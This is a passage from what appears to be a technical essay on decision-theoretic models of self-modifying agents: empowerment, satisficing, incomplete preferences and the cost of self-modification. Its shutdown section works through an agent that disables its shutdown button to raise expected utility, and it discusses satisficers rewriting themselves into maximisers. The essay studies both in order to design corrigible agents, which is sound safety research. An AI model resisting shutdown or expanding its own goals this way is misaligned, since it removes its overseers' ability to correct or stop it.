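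Entropy-seeking can fail even without random patterns. Leike and Hutter give an example with two equally likely hypotheses, in which the environment may end before the agent observes anything. One action has a 0.1 probability of yielding an observation that reveals which hypothesis is true. The other yields an observation with probability 0.5, but that observation is the same under both hypotheses. If the agent computes entropy from these raw probabilities, the uninformative action scores 0.5 and the informative one about 0.43. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 changes the scores to 0 for the uninformative action and 1 for the informative one, so the agent chooses the informative action.

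An information-seeking agent visits the sign once and then has nothing more to learn from it. If it eventually learned everything it could, every action would score 0, leaving it in the same position as the indifferent agent described earlier. But it learns thoroughly. Leike and Hutter report that it also comes to predict the results of actions it does not take, which an ordinary reward-seeking agent generally does not. No real computer could run the ideal version. They prove only that a program could approach a nearly optimal policy in the limit, though it could never determine how close it was.

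Static does not raise a robot's empowerment, because the robot's actions have no effect on the patterns. But an agent that maximises empowerment may never explore. Salge and colleagues say that high empowerment is "perfectly satisfactory" even if the agent knows little about its environment. They also warn that the agent will not seek a state that someone wants it to reach unless that state offers many options. A parcel robot that maximises empowerment would avoid a bin at the end of a corridor.

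An agent's empowerment depends as much on what it can sense as on what it can do. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes a robot that can push a box but cannot sense where the box is, so pushing it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) models the sensor explicitly and uses it to select which aspects of the future the agent seeks to control. Empowerment can be calculated without specifying a task, but the choice of sensor can partly determine what the agent tries to do.

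Each standard favours different self-modifications. Suppose the robot's colour sensor is right 60% of the time, and it could install one that is right 90% of the time. One look at the sign would then yield about 0.53 bits instead of 0.03, so an information-seeking agent has a reason to upgrade. An agent that maximises empowerment gains from a new kind of movement, because a sixth reachable position on the open floor raises its score from 2.32 to 2.58 bits.

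A better program for choosing actions would not change the empowerment of the robot's present state, because the formula already assumes that the agent can choose freely. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains that the maximising probabilities are used to score a state and do not predict behaviour. The better program would benefit the robot only by helping it reach states with higher scores.

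### Whether the standard is a terminal goal

The main objection to all these models is that the higher-order objective is itself a fixed terminal goal. By the rough test given earlier, a goal is terminal if the agent would keep it after learning that it served no further goal. Gershman's agent drops the learnable goal once it knows what to expect from it, but it never stops seeking positive surprise. By this test, positive surprise is its terminal goal, and the goals it chooses are instrumental.

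The flat version of the model, which Gershman concedes can always be written, supports the formal part of this. In this version, the current goal and the estimate $\hat V$ are part of the state, choosing a goal is one more action, and $\delta_t$ is the reward at each step. If a fixed learning rule computes $\hat V$ from the agent's past actions and observations, $\delta_t$ depends only on the history. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $\delta_t$ is an ordinary utility function $u$, so the agent fits the standard model.

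One response is to let the agent revise the standard as well. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026), a preprint, uses the term "proxy teleology" for systems whose criterion of success comes from outside, and requires an autonomous system to be able to revise its own criterion. Its formal rule determines which new purposes are admissible but not which of them the system adopts. The dilemma Petersen took from Hume remains, because either a fixed rule selects among the admissible purposes or the choice is arbitrary.

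*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that adaptive agents have a terminal goal, which is to persist, but denies that any numerical reward can represent it. It argues that organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, have no common ranking. That may be true of comparisons between organisms, but a grasshopper might still be able to rank all the options open to it. The argument works only if a single agent leaves some of its own options unranked.

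The objection therefore seems correct for any agent whose higher-order objective stays fixed. It applies less neatly to PowerPlay, which accepts the first valid pair of task and solver instead of the best one, but PowerPlay's acceptance rule is also fixed.

The two-level form can still be the better model. It gives the agent a smaller problem to solve once it has a goal, and it predicts that the agent will pursue even an odd goal efficiently. Gershman cites experiments by Chu and Schulz (2023) with children aged four and five. When told to fetch stickers from a box, all the children walked straight to it, but when invited to play, most followed a spiral marked on the floor. The spiral is a poor route to the stickers but an efficient way to play a game about following spirals. Persisting with a chosen goal can be a weakness, but it may also help when many goals compete for attention or rewards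 are rare.

The main benefit for self-modification is that the model separates a change of goal from a change of standard. An agent that moves on from a goal it has mastered is still following the same standard. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the standard, and in the table above this makes the agent switch from the learnable goal to the mastered one, although no estimate has changed. A modeller can let the agent change goals freely but require a stricter test before it changes $\alpha$, or add "metagoals" that limit how far its goals may change.

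## Modelling an agent that stops at good enough or leaves options unranked

PowerPlay accepts the first valid modification it finds, even if a better one exists. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon had developed a general model of this way of choosing in the 1950s. His agent, called a satisficer, accepts any option that reaches its aspiration level.

### Simon's satisficer

A maximiser needs a value for every outcome, a complete ranking of those values and usually a probability for each outcome. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, saw no evidence that people can do these calculations in complex situations. In his simplest alternative, an outcome scores 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. The agent looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes, then for an action whose possible outcomes all lie in that set. It needs no probabilities because it rejects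 any action that could lead to an unsatisfactory outcome.

Stopping at a good enough option can greatly shorten the search. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about $10^{24}$ variations. When he looked only for a move that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tried.

Simon also considers someone selling a house who treats any price above $15,000 as satisfactory, even though $25,000 would be better than $16,000. He points out that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or reject each before seeing the next. Taking the first satisfactory offer is then a workable rule.

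The aspiration level rises when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls when it doesn't. Simon doesn't specify a formula for this. Suppose the parcel robot raises its level by 0.1 after a round of search in which the first rewrite it tries is satisfactory, and lowers it by 0.1 after a round in which none is. It starts with a level of 0.6, and the first rewrite it tries gets 0.8 of the parcels right. It installs that rewrite and raises its level to 0.7, which the new program meets, so it stops searching. Later the parcels become harder to read, and the share it gets right drops to 0.5. It searches again, and the best rewrite it finds gets 0.6 right, so it lowers its level to 0.6 and accepts that rewrite in the next round.

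An agent can also respond to failure by considering more options. Simon calls an agent more persistent the more it does this and the less it lowers its level. Both responses make the agent more likely to find something satisfactory eventually. Raising the level matters more for self-improvement, because a robot with a fixed level stops for good once it reaches that level. If the level keeps rising, the robot goes on improving for as long as improvements are easy to find.

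A maximiser can use an acceptance level too. Simon shows that a seller who knows the probabilities of future offers should set today's level at the expected price from waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and the seller must accept the third. Waiting for the third is worth $15,000 on average, so that is the level on day two. The seller would therefore turn down $12,000 on day two and wait, which makes the expected price from day two onward (15,000 + 15,000 + 18,000)/3 = $16,000. That is the level on day one. An observer who saw only the falling levels could mistake this seller for a satisficer. Simon's satisficer doesn't know the probabilities, so it starts with a high level and adjusts it as offers come in.

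### Satisficing and bounded utility

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) distinguishes a satisficer from a maximiser whose utility function stops rising at a certain point, though some writers equate the two. Armstrong's satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a set level, such as nine paperclips, so it also differs from Simon's, which checks every possible outcome.

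| Plan | Expected paperclips | Chance of at least nine |
|---|---|---|
| Make nine for certain | 9 | 1 |
| Try to make ten, with a 5% risk of making none | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Gamble on a 10% chance of 100 | 10 | 0.1 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips takes the gamble. Armstrong's satisficer accepts any of the three plans. Simon's satisficer accepts only the first plan, and so does an agent that maximises a bounded utility function equal to 1 for nine or more paperclips and 0 for fewer.

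Those last two agents behave differently if the first plan is removed. The bounded maximiser takes the second plan and keeps trying to improve its odds, which Armstrong pictures as obsessively counting the paperclips it has already made. Simon's satisficer finds neither remaining plan satisfactory, so it lowers its aspiration level or looks for other plans.

One commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out an odd result of applying the level to an expected value. Armstrong's satisficer would accept a $10^{-100}$ chance of making $10^{101}$ paperclips, because the expected value is ten. A modeller therefore has to specify whether the level applies to each outcome or only to the average.

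### Aiming for a target

Neither kind of satisficer objects to overshooting. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and his colleagues have designed "aspiration-based" agents, whose goals can set an upper limit as well as a lower one. In the simplest version, the agent has to make the expected total of some quantity equal a target. It works as follows:

1. For each action, compute the lowest and highest expected totals the agent could still reach after taking it.
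2. Give each action its own target, which is the current target or, if that is out of reach, the nearest total within reach.
3. Pick one action whose target is at or below the current one and another whose target is at or above it.
4. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current one.
5. After seeing the result, put the new target at the same relative position in the new range.

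Suppose the parcel robot has to deliver five parcels on average. If it reaches the depot, it can load either four or eight.

| First action | Result | Expected totals within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in | No deliveries | 0 |
| Main road | Certain to reach the depot | 4 to 8 |
| Short cut | Reaches the depot with probability 3/4, otherwise returns empty | 3 to 6 |

Suppose the robot picks "stay in" and "short cut" as its two candidates. The short cut's own target is already 5, so the robot takes it with probability 1. Five is two thirds of the way from 3 to 6, so if the robot reaches the depot, its new target is two thirds of the way from 4 to 8, which is 6⅔. To meet that target on average, it loads eight parcels with probability 2/3 and four with probability 1/3. If it returns empty, the new target is 0. The overall average is 3/4 × 6⅔ = 5, as required.

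*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The goal becomes a set of acceptable combinations, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. The algorithm keeps the quantities separate instead of merging them into one score. It approximates the set of achievable combinations by mixing reference policies, one more than the number of quantities. The paper proves that the algorithm meets any achievable goal, provided the agent has a correct model of a finite environment in which no state can recur.

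The guarantee covers only averages. A robot with a target of four parcels could toss a coin to decide between delivering eight and delivering none, and its average would meet the target exactly. Many policies usually meet a given target, so Dima and colleagues add safety criteria that favour cautious actions to choose among them. Any protection against extreme behaviour has to come largely from those criteria, because the coin toss also meets the target.

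### Keeping variables within limits

Some agents aim only to keep certain variables within limits. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built an early example, the homeostat, in the 1940s. It had four linked electrical units, each with a needle whose movement depended on all four. A unit kept its settings as long as its needle stayed within limits. When the needle crossed a limit, a switch moved the unit to a new setting from a randomly ordered list, and the switching continued until the whole machine was stable.

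The homeostat modifies itself without estimating any gain. It keeps its current settings until a variable crosses a limit, then tries others blindly. This takes few tries if many settings are stable. Suppose an agent has ten variables, and a random setting keeps each one within its limits half the time. If every failure resets all ten, the agent needs $2^{10}=1{,}024$ tries on average. If the variables are independent and the agent resets only those that fail, it needs about five rounds.

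*Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, by Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, proposes an agent that looks ahead to avoid certain states, called "repellors", instead of trying to reach goal states. An action's "liveness" score is the probability that the agent will avoid the repellors forever after taking it. The score is meant to avoid having to choose an arbitrary planning horizon, since rewards summed over an endless future may not have a finite total, whereas a probability never exceeds 1.

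Their main example is an insurance company that is ruined if its capital falls below zero. With starting capital $u$, premium income $c$ per unit of time, claims arriving at rate $\mu$ and an average claim of $1/\lambda$, the probability of ruin at any time in the future is

$$\psi(u)=\frac{\mu}{c\lambda}\,e^{(\mu/c-\lambda)u}$$

For $u=1$, $c=0.2$, $\mu=0.5$ and $\lambda=5$, this is about 0.04, so the company has a 96% chance of surviving forever. Suppose it could reorganise itself to raise its income from 0.2 to 0.25. If the change were free, survival would rise to 98%. If it used 0.3 of the company's capital, survival would fall to about 95%, because the company would be more exposed to an early run of claims. The change is worthwhile only if it uses less than about 0.24 of the capital.

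Zimmermann and colleagues also simulate a company that holds either cash or shares. With the same premiums and claims, the cash company is ruined in month 273 and the share company survives all 302 months. The result comes from a single run over a period that includes the stock market growth of the 1990s. The cash company was also bound to fail eventually, because its average monthly claims (0.02) exceeded its monthly premium (0.01). Still, the example shows that the safer-looking action can have the lower liveness.

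An agent that maximises liveness still has a terminal goal, survival, because its utility function assigns 1 to any endless history without ruin and 0 to any other. It becomes a satisficer rather than a maximiser if it accepts any option with a liveness of at least, say, 95%. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend negative goals as a complement to positive ones, which suits an agent that pursues some other goal and treats survival as a constraint.

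### Whether satisficers become maximisers

Armstrong argues that self-modification undermines satisficing. A maximiser of $U$ produces at least as much expected $U$ as a satisficer of $U$, unless other agents penalise maximisers. If a satisficer has some strategy that reaches its target level of expected $U$, it can also reach that level by turning itself into a maximiser and letting the maximiser choose the strategy. For an agent that can easily rewrite itself, this may be simpler than carrying out a complicated strategy. He concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers prevent this self-modification.

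The argument shows that a satisficer is permitted to become a maximiser, which is weaker than the title's claim that it would "want" to. A satisficer that already expects to reach its required level has no reason to prefer the change, and a commenter asked why it wouldn't stay as it was. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser always meets the required level, whereas remaining a satisficer might not. A satisficer would therefore prefer the change only if staying the same would leave it short of that level.

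Another commenter, BruceyB, gave an example. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer, she would take the nine, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser, she would refuse the nine and get ten, so her expected total would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9, and she therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser to meet her threshold.

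But Sally doesn't need to become a maximiser in general, because a rewrite that made her refuse nine paperclips on this one occasion would also give her 9. She could also refuse the nine without any rewrite if she chose a whole plan at the start and kept to it. Armstrong accepted the example and added that a satisficer that plans this way would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. It does so only when no plan short of the best one reaches its level. With a level of 8.5, Sally could take the nine.

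A satisficer that is merely allowed to become a maximiser may still become one eventually, much as random choice can give an indifferent program a goal. If one in ten acceptable rewrites creates a maximiser, a satisficer that picks at random has an 88% chance ($1-0.9^{20}$) of becoming one within 20 modifications, and a maximiser would have little reason to change back. An agent makes fewer of these random choices if it stops modifying itself once it is satisfied, or if it takes the effort of searching into account.

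In 2015 Armstrong wrote that the more serious problem with a satisficer is that its behaviour is undefined. If pressing a button is good enough, the agent may just press it, or it may build a machine that turns the universe into cream cheese before pressing it. It might also become a maximiser of something unrelated. Armstrong noted that for almost any function $v$, either a maximiser of $v$ or a maximiser of $-v$ would press the button. Modellers therefore can't predict much about a satisficer until they add a rule for choosing among acceptable options, such as taking the one that changes the least.

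Armstrong returned to the subject in 2017 with agents that do not become maximisers. If the aspiration-based robot's target is exactly five parcels, it has a reason to reject a successor that maximises deliveries, because that successor would deliver eight. But the guarantee concerns only averages, so the robot could install the maximiser with probability 5/8 and a program that stays in with probability 3/8, for an average of 5/8 × 8 = 5. The target rules out installing the maximiser with certainty, but the modeller must also restrict extreme outcomes to rule out installing it at random.

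### Leaving options unranked

Simon's paper also covers agents that cannot put all their values on one scale. A person may compare jobs by salary, climate and prestige without a fixed rate for trading one against another. Simon has the agent set a separate aspiration level for each value and accept any option that meets them all. A more recent approach keeps the comparisons the agent can make and leaves options unranked where it cannot compare them.

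An agent that leaves some options unranked has incomplete preferences. The planner mentioned earlier, for example, does not rank a cheap, risky route (A) against an expensive, safe one (B). If it could also take the first route at a slightly higher price (A-minus), it would prefer A to A-minus but rank neither against B. The philosopher Elliott Thornley represents such preferences with an imprecise exchange rate. In this example, the planner gives cheapness a range of weights from 0.4 to 0.6, and safety the remainder.

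| Option | Cheapness | Safety | Score if cheapness weighs 0.4 | Score if cheapness weighs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| A-minus | 9 | 0 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The planner ranks one option above another only if the first scores higher at every permitted weight. A scores higher than A-minus at both ends of the range, but whether B scores higher than either of them depends on the weight. No single utility function can represent this pattern, because it would have to give B the same number as both A and A-minus, which would make A and A-minus equal.

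A planner that leaves options unranked can lose by trading. It may swap A for B because it doesn't prefer A to B, then swap B for A-minus, which is worse than A, for the same reason. It could have kept A. Thornley blocks this with a rule that the planner never settles on an option worse than one it already turned down. After giving up A, the planner can keep B or return to A if it gets the chance, but it must refuse A-minus. The rule requires the planner to remember its earlier options.

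A planner could also avoid the loss by trading only for options it strictly prefers, but then it can miss a gain. If it holds A-minus and can swap it for B and then B for A, it refuses the first swap and never reaches A. Thornley's broader "Caprice Rule" avoids both the loss and the missed gain. The planner compares whole sequences of trades, discards any that ends with a worse result than another available sequence, and picks arbitrarily from the rest. It would discard "keep A-minus" because another sequence ends with A.

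### Whether the agent will fill the gaps

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent that leaves some options unranked has a reason to modify itself until a utility function can represent its preferences. They picture the agent as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy last and David ranks it first. John therefore vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so they are sometimes left with mushroom although both would rather have pepperoni.

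Before any offers arrive, they can agree to give up these two vetoes, each with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Suppose that without the agreement they would get mushroom 40% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 30%. If the agreement moves ten percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni, they get mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. Both people gain, and the pair is now more willing to trade between options it used to leave unranked. Repeating the step removes every preference gap that prevents the pair from having a utility function.

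Wentworth and Lorell say that their argument is not fully rigorous. It assumes that John and David expect the same offers, and that they think ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or a training process could do the thinking ahead.

In a comment on the post, Thornley replied that the gain depends on the veto rule. A planner that foresees the trades and follows the Caprice Rule already avoids ending up with mushroom when pepperoni was available, so the agreement adds nothing. Without that foresight, a planner won't know what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. He accepts that a far-sighted designer might fill the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences, but thinks designers may prefer to keep them.

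Wentworth answered that a real agent can think ahead without knowing which trades it will be offered. Suppose the planner holds A-minus and can swap it for B, with a 50% chance of later being able to swap B for A. If it takes B, and then A whenever it can, it averages 5 for cheapness and 5 for safety, so the plan is worth 5 at every weight. Keeping A-minus is worth 3.6 at one end of the range of weights and 5.4 at the other, so the planner doesn't rank the two plans. On Thornley's view, either choice is reasonable.

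Another commenter objected that taking B would never turn out worse than keeping A-minus, and would sometimes turn out better. Thornley replied that agents required to always choose this way could end up with circular preferences. That seems a good reason to reject the requirement, but the planner that keeps A-minus sometimes misses a result it prefers.

Sami Petersen (not the Petersen discussed earlier) supports Thornley with proofs in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and rules out any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point. He proves that an agent using this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the results. The proof covers decision problems of any size, as long as the agent knows their structure.

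Petersen also considers whether repeated choices would gradually make the agent behave as though its preferences were complete. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it had to choose hay. He proves that if an agent doesn't know which decisions lie ahead, its choices fill none of the gaps in its preferences when no new options appear. Even when new options do appear, some sets of options remain unranked however many choices the agent makes.

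These results remove one reason for an agent to fill the gaps in its preferences, but it may fill them without a reason. Thornley conceded in the same discussion that an agent with unranked options may be indifferent to completing its preferences. If it comes to prefer A to B, it will choose A, which its present preferences already allow. The agent is therefore free to modify itself without preferring to, like a satisficer that already meets its threshold. Thornley suggests training the agent to value its current pattern of preferences, though he would not want to rely on this.

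### Unranked options and shutdown

Thornley became interested in incomplete preferences through the problem of designing capable agents that let people switch them off. He proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) notes that some natural solutions deny the assumption that the agent doesn't care about interference with the button in itself. Thornley's own solution is to remove the agent's preference about shutdown.

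Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST-agent ranks many pairs of lives of the same length, but leaves every pair of different lengths unranked. Thornley shows that, with some further conditions, it will maximise expected utility while ignoring how its actions change the probability of each length. For example, when deciding whether to spend resources on disabling its shutdown button, it would ignore how doing so changes its chance of being shut down at each step.

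| Action | Utility if shutdown is early | Utility if shutdown is late | Chance that shutdown is late | Ordinary expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Disable the button | 2 | 5 | 0.9 | 4.7 |

An ordinary maximiser disables the button because doing so yields 4.7 rather than 4.5. The POST-agent compares early shutdown only with early shutdown, and late only with late. Disabling the button loses 1 in each comparison, so the agent does not disable it.

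Thornley defines an agent as lacking a preference between two options when it chooses between them at random. To train agents to do this, he lowers the reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, and prevents the agent from observing or remembering which lengths it chose before. He and his colleagues report that the method works for simple reinforcement learning agents.

The table also shows when a POST-agent would reject a successor that prefers longer lives. If the successor would disable the button despite the loss shown, it scores lower than the present agent at both lengths, so the present agent has a reason to reject it. This supports an argument that Thornley mentions but had not found convincing in its short form, that filling a gap in the agent's preferences can lead to choices elsewhere that the agent already disprefers. If disabling the button caused no loss, the successor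 would score 3 and 6, the same as the present agent, which would then have no reason to reject it.

Training an agent to disregard how long it lives may make it less useful. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", or loss of performance. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, the figures for disabling the button could also apply to maintaining the battery, and the POST-agent would refuse to maintain it. It would still accept a rewrite that raised its utility at both lifespans, for example from 3 and 6 to 4 and 8, because it would gain however long it ran.

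## Writing the rule for when a modification is worth its cost

The POST-agent considered rewrites that took no time or resources. Most modifications do, so the basic rule is to accept one if the successor's expected discounted value, minus the cost of the change and the value lost while making it, exceeds the value of staying unchanged.

### From computations to modifications

The rule has its roots in metareasoning, the study of how an agent should decide what to think about and for how long. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing* (1991) treats each computation as an action with a price. Let $\alpha$ be the action the agent would take now, and $\alpha_S$ the action it would take after computation $S$. As Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, summarises the formulas, the value of $S$ is

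$$V(S)=U(\alpha_S)-U(\alpha)-TC(|S|)$$

where $TC(|S|)$ is the cost of the time that $S$ takes. The agent runs whichever computation has the highest value, repeats this until no value is positive, and then acts. A computation that could not change the action has no benefit, however much the agent learns from it. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives a fuller definition, which also counts the benefits and costs of the computations that follow. The principle is still in use. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies it to software agents that operate graphical interfaces, where gathering evidence and checking results also take time.

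An ordinary computation improves one decision, but a self-modification can improve every decision after it. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021) covers an intermediate case, in which planning first changes the rate at which the agent later gains utility. To extend the rule to self-modification, suppose a change takes $k$ steps. Let $L$ be the value the agent loses during those steps and $C$ any other cost. If staying unchanged will be worth as much after $k$ steps as it is now, the agent should accept when

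$$\gamma^{k}\,(V_{\text{new}}-V_{\text{old}})>L+C$$

The left side is the lasting benefit, discounted because it starts $k$ steps late. Using the agent's present utility function for both values is a modelling choice. The rule omits the resources needed to estimate $V_{\text{new}}$, and it leaves open whether an estimate is enough or the agent needs a proof, as the Gödel machine does.

### A change that takes ten steps

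Suppose an agent earns 0.50 a step. A change would raise that to 0.55, but it takes ten steps in which the agent earns nothing. Staying unchanged is worth $0.50/(1-\gamma)$ and changing is worth $\gamma^{10}\times 0.55/(1-\gamma)$. The change therefore pays only if

$$\gamma^{10}>\frac{0.50}{0.55}\approx 0.909$$

which requires $\gamma$ to exceed about 0.9905. At $\gamma=0.99$ the agent should refuse, because changing is worth 49.7 and staying is worth 50. At $\gamma=0.995$ it should accept, because the benefit is 9.5 and the lost earnings come to 4.9, a net gain of 4.6.

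Without discounting, the agent loses 5 and earns it back at 0.05 a step, which takes 100 steps. An agent that expects to run for fewer than 110 steps in total should refuse the modification, however patient it is. If the agent runs forever without discounting, both options have infinite value, so the rule can't rank them.

### Changes that may break the agent

Now suppose the change has a probability $q$ of breaking the agent, so that it never earns anything again. The condition becomes $(1-q)\,\gamma^{10}>0.909$. If the agent can restore its old program after the ten steps, it loses only that time when a change fails.

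| Chance of breaking | $\gamma$ needed if the break is permanent | $\gamma$ needed if the agent can restore its old program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9905 | 0.9905 |
| 1% | 0.9915 | 0.9906 |
| 5% | 0.9956 | 0.9910 |
| 9% | 0.9999 | 0.9913 |
| 51% | none is high enough | 0.9952 |

If breaks are permanent, no agent should accept a risk above one in eleven, or about 9.1%, for a 10% rise in earnings.

The 51% in the last row comes from a real system, the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analysed its public logs and found that on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, only 49% of its attempts to edit itself produced a working agent. When the initial agent made all the edits, the figure was 33%. If every failure had been permanent, a successor would have had to earn more than twice as much as its parent to justify the risk. But the system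 keeps its earlier agents in an archive, so a failed edit uses up an attempt and leaves the parent intact. In the table, a 51% risk with a backup requires slightly less patience than a 5% risk without one.

An edit that repairs some tasks can break others. He reports that a typical edit repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. The modeller has to subtract those losses from $V_{\text{new}}$, along with any loss of the ability to generalise, which is the danger that led Wang and colleagues to propose a cap on capacity.

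### Small gains that are not worth the cost

If making a change involves any fixed loss, the agent should ignore gains below some threshold. At $\gamma=0.995$, losing ten steps is worthwhile only if earnings rise by at least 5.1%, so the agent earning 0.50 should ignore any gain below about 0.026 a step. It should refuse a single change that adds 0.01, but accept three such changes if it can make them all in the same ten steps, because together they add 0.03. An agent that faces fixed losses may therefore go a long time without changing and then make several improvements at once.

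The smallest worthwhile gain grows as the agent improves, because a better agent loses more by stopping work. An agent that earns 0.80 a step needs a gain of 0.041. If the maximum is 1 a step, an agent that already earns more than 0.951 should refuse every ten-step change, even one that would raise it to that maximum.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, derive a similar ceiling from the difficulty of checking a gain. A harness is the prompts, code and tools around a language model, and their agents modify the harness but not the model. Suppose the agent fails a share $Z$ of its tasks, and a candidate may change its average score on the tasks it used to get right by up to $\delta$. To guarantee an overall gain of at least $m$, improvements on failed tasks must add

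$$m+(1-Z)\,\delta$$

to the overall score. With $Z=0.4$, $\delta=0.05$ and $m=0.01$, that is 0.04, or an average improvement of ten percentage points on the failed tasks.

As the agent gets better, it has fewer failures left to repair and more successes at risk. If each task scores 1 or 0, and measurement error adds up to 0.02, Cai and colleagues' basic rule cannot approve any further improvement once the agent succeeds on about 93.3% of tasks. This ceiling arises partly because the rule assumes that a candidate may lose the full $\delta$. They show that measuring each candidate's actual losses allows the agent to go beyond the ceiling. But confirming ever smaller gains can require more and more testing, and at some point the gain may not justify it.

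### When waiting is better

The household robot delayed a rewrite it could not undo because it was unsure of its goal. An agent that knows its goal can have the same reason to delay if it is unsure how good the successor will be. Suppose the successor in the ten-step example will earn either 0.65 or 0.45, at even odds. The average is still 0.55. The agent can keep working at 0.50 for 60 steps while someone else tests the change, and then decide. With $\gamma=0.995$, the options are worth:

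| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| Refuse | 100 |
| Accept now, with no way back | 104.6 |
| Wait 60 steps for the result, then decide | 108.8 |
| Accept now, and restore the old program if the new one is worse | 109.4 |

Accepting passes the basic rule, since 104.6 is more than 100, but waiting is better because the agent can then avoid the bad successor. Waiting is better than accepting permanently if the result arrives within about 187 steps. If the agent can restore its old program without further loss as soon as it sees how the new one performs, it has no reason to wait. The basic rule should therefore compare accepting now with every available alternative, including accepting later.

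The best choice also depends on what the agent already earns. It should accept immediately if it earns less than about 0.47 a step, wait if it earns between about 0.47 and 0.62, and refuse if it earns more, because even the good successor would not then make up for the ten lost steps. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves a general result of this kind for an agent that gives up a fixed amount of utility for each piece of evidence. If one of its options has a known value, the agent should gather more evidence when that value lies within a certain range, and otherwise stop and choose. The range can be empty if each piece of evidence uses up too much utility.

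An agent that considers only one more piece of evidence at a time may stop too early. Suppose a rewrite has a 25% chance of being worth +1 and a 75% chance of being worth −1, and each test is right 70% of the time. After one favourable test, the chance that the rewrite is good is only 44%, so the agent would reject the rewrite whatever the result, and a single test seems worthless. Two favourable tests raise the chance to 64%, and a plan to accept the rewrite only if both tests are favourable is worth 0.055 on average, before accounting for the tests themselves. If each test reduces the payoff by 0.02 and the agent runs the second only when the first is favourable, the plan still gains 0.027 on average.

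Hay and colleagues also prove a limit on this kind of delay. On average, the best policy runs no more tests than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a test. Perfect information is worth 0.25 here, so the average is at most 12.5 tests.

### Why an unlimited agent never modifies itself

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proves that an agent will never choose to modify itself under three conditions:

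- it has enough resources to calculate the best action and successor after every history;
- the environment has no access to the agent except through its observations and actions;
- it changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some successor were worth more than the present policy after some history. Since the value of each is an average over possible percepts, the successor must do better after at least one percept. But the present policy already chooses the best action and successor after every percept, so no successor can do better.

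In the ten-step example, an agent that met these conditions would already be earning 0.55 if any policy allowed it. The example makes sense only if something, such as too little time or memory, prevents the agent from finding or running the better policy. Everitt and colleagues mention modifications that save computing time while leaving behaviour essentially the same. These don't help an agent that computes instantly and without using resources, but they can help one that has to act before it finishes computing.

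Hibbard argues that an agent that takes its own limits into account will try to increase its resources, because better approximations lead to more utility. But to calculate $V_{\text{new}}$ exactly, the agent would have to work out what it would do with greater resources, which it doesn't have yet. He proposes that the agent learn a model of itself from its own history and use it to predict how much a change would help. He cites work on chess programs that found an approximate relationship between how many moves ahead a program searches and its playing strength, which lets a designer estimate how strong an improved program will be before building it. An agent that has never changed its resources has no record of how such changes affect it, and would have to rely on evidence from other agents.

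The agent's beliefs need separate treatment because an agent that uses its present beliefs to predict what will happen cannot see that different beliefs would predict better. Hibbard therefore has the agent improve its model of the environment by comparing predictions with past observations. He treats this as part of the agent's design instead of an action it chooses for its expected utility.

### What counts as a gain

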